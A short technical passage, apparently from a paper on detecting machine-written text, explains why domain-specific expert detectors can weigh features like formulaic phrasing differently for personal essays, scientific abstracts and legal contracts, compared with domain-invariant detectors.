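This design suits features whose meaning depends on the domain. For example, formulaic phrasing might suggest that a machine wrote a personal essay, but people also write formulaic scientific abstracts. A detector restricted to features with the same meaning everywhere would have to ignore formulaic phrasing, while a set of experts could use it as evidence for essays and discount it for abstracts.

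As with LADDER, the experts help with a new domain only if domains that look alike also follow similar rules. A legal contract might look most like a scientific abstract to the domain classifier, yet contain standard clauses that the expert on abstracts mistakes for machine writing. An invariant detector avoids that error if it ignores standard phrasing, but it needs enough other evidence to tell human writing from machine writing.
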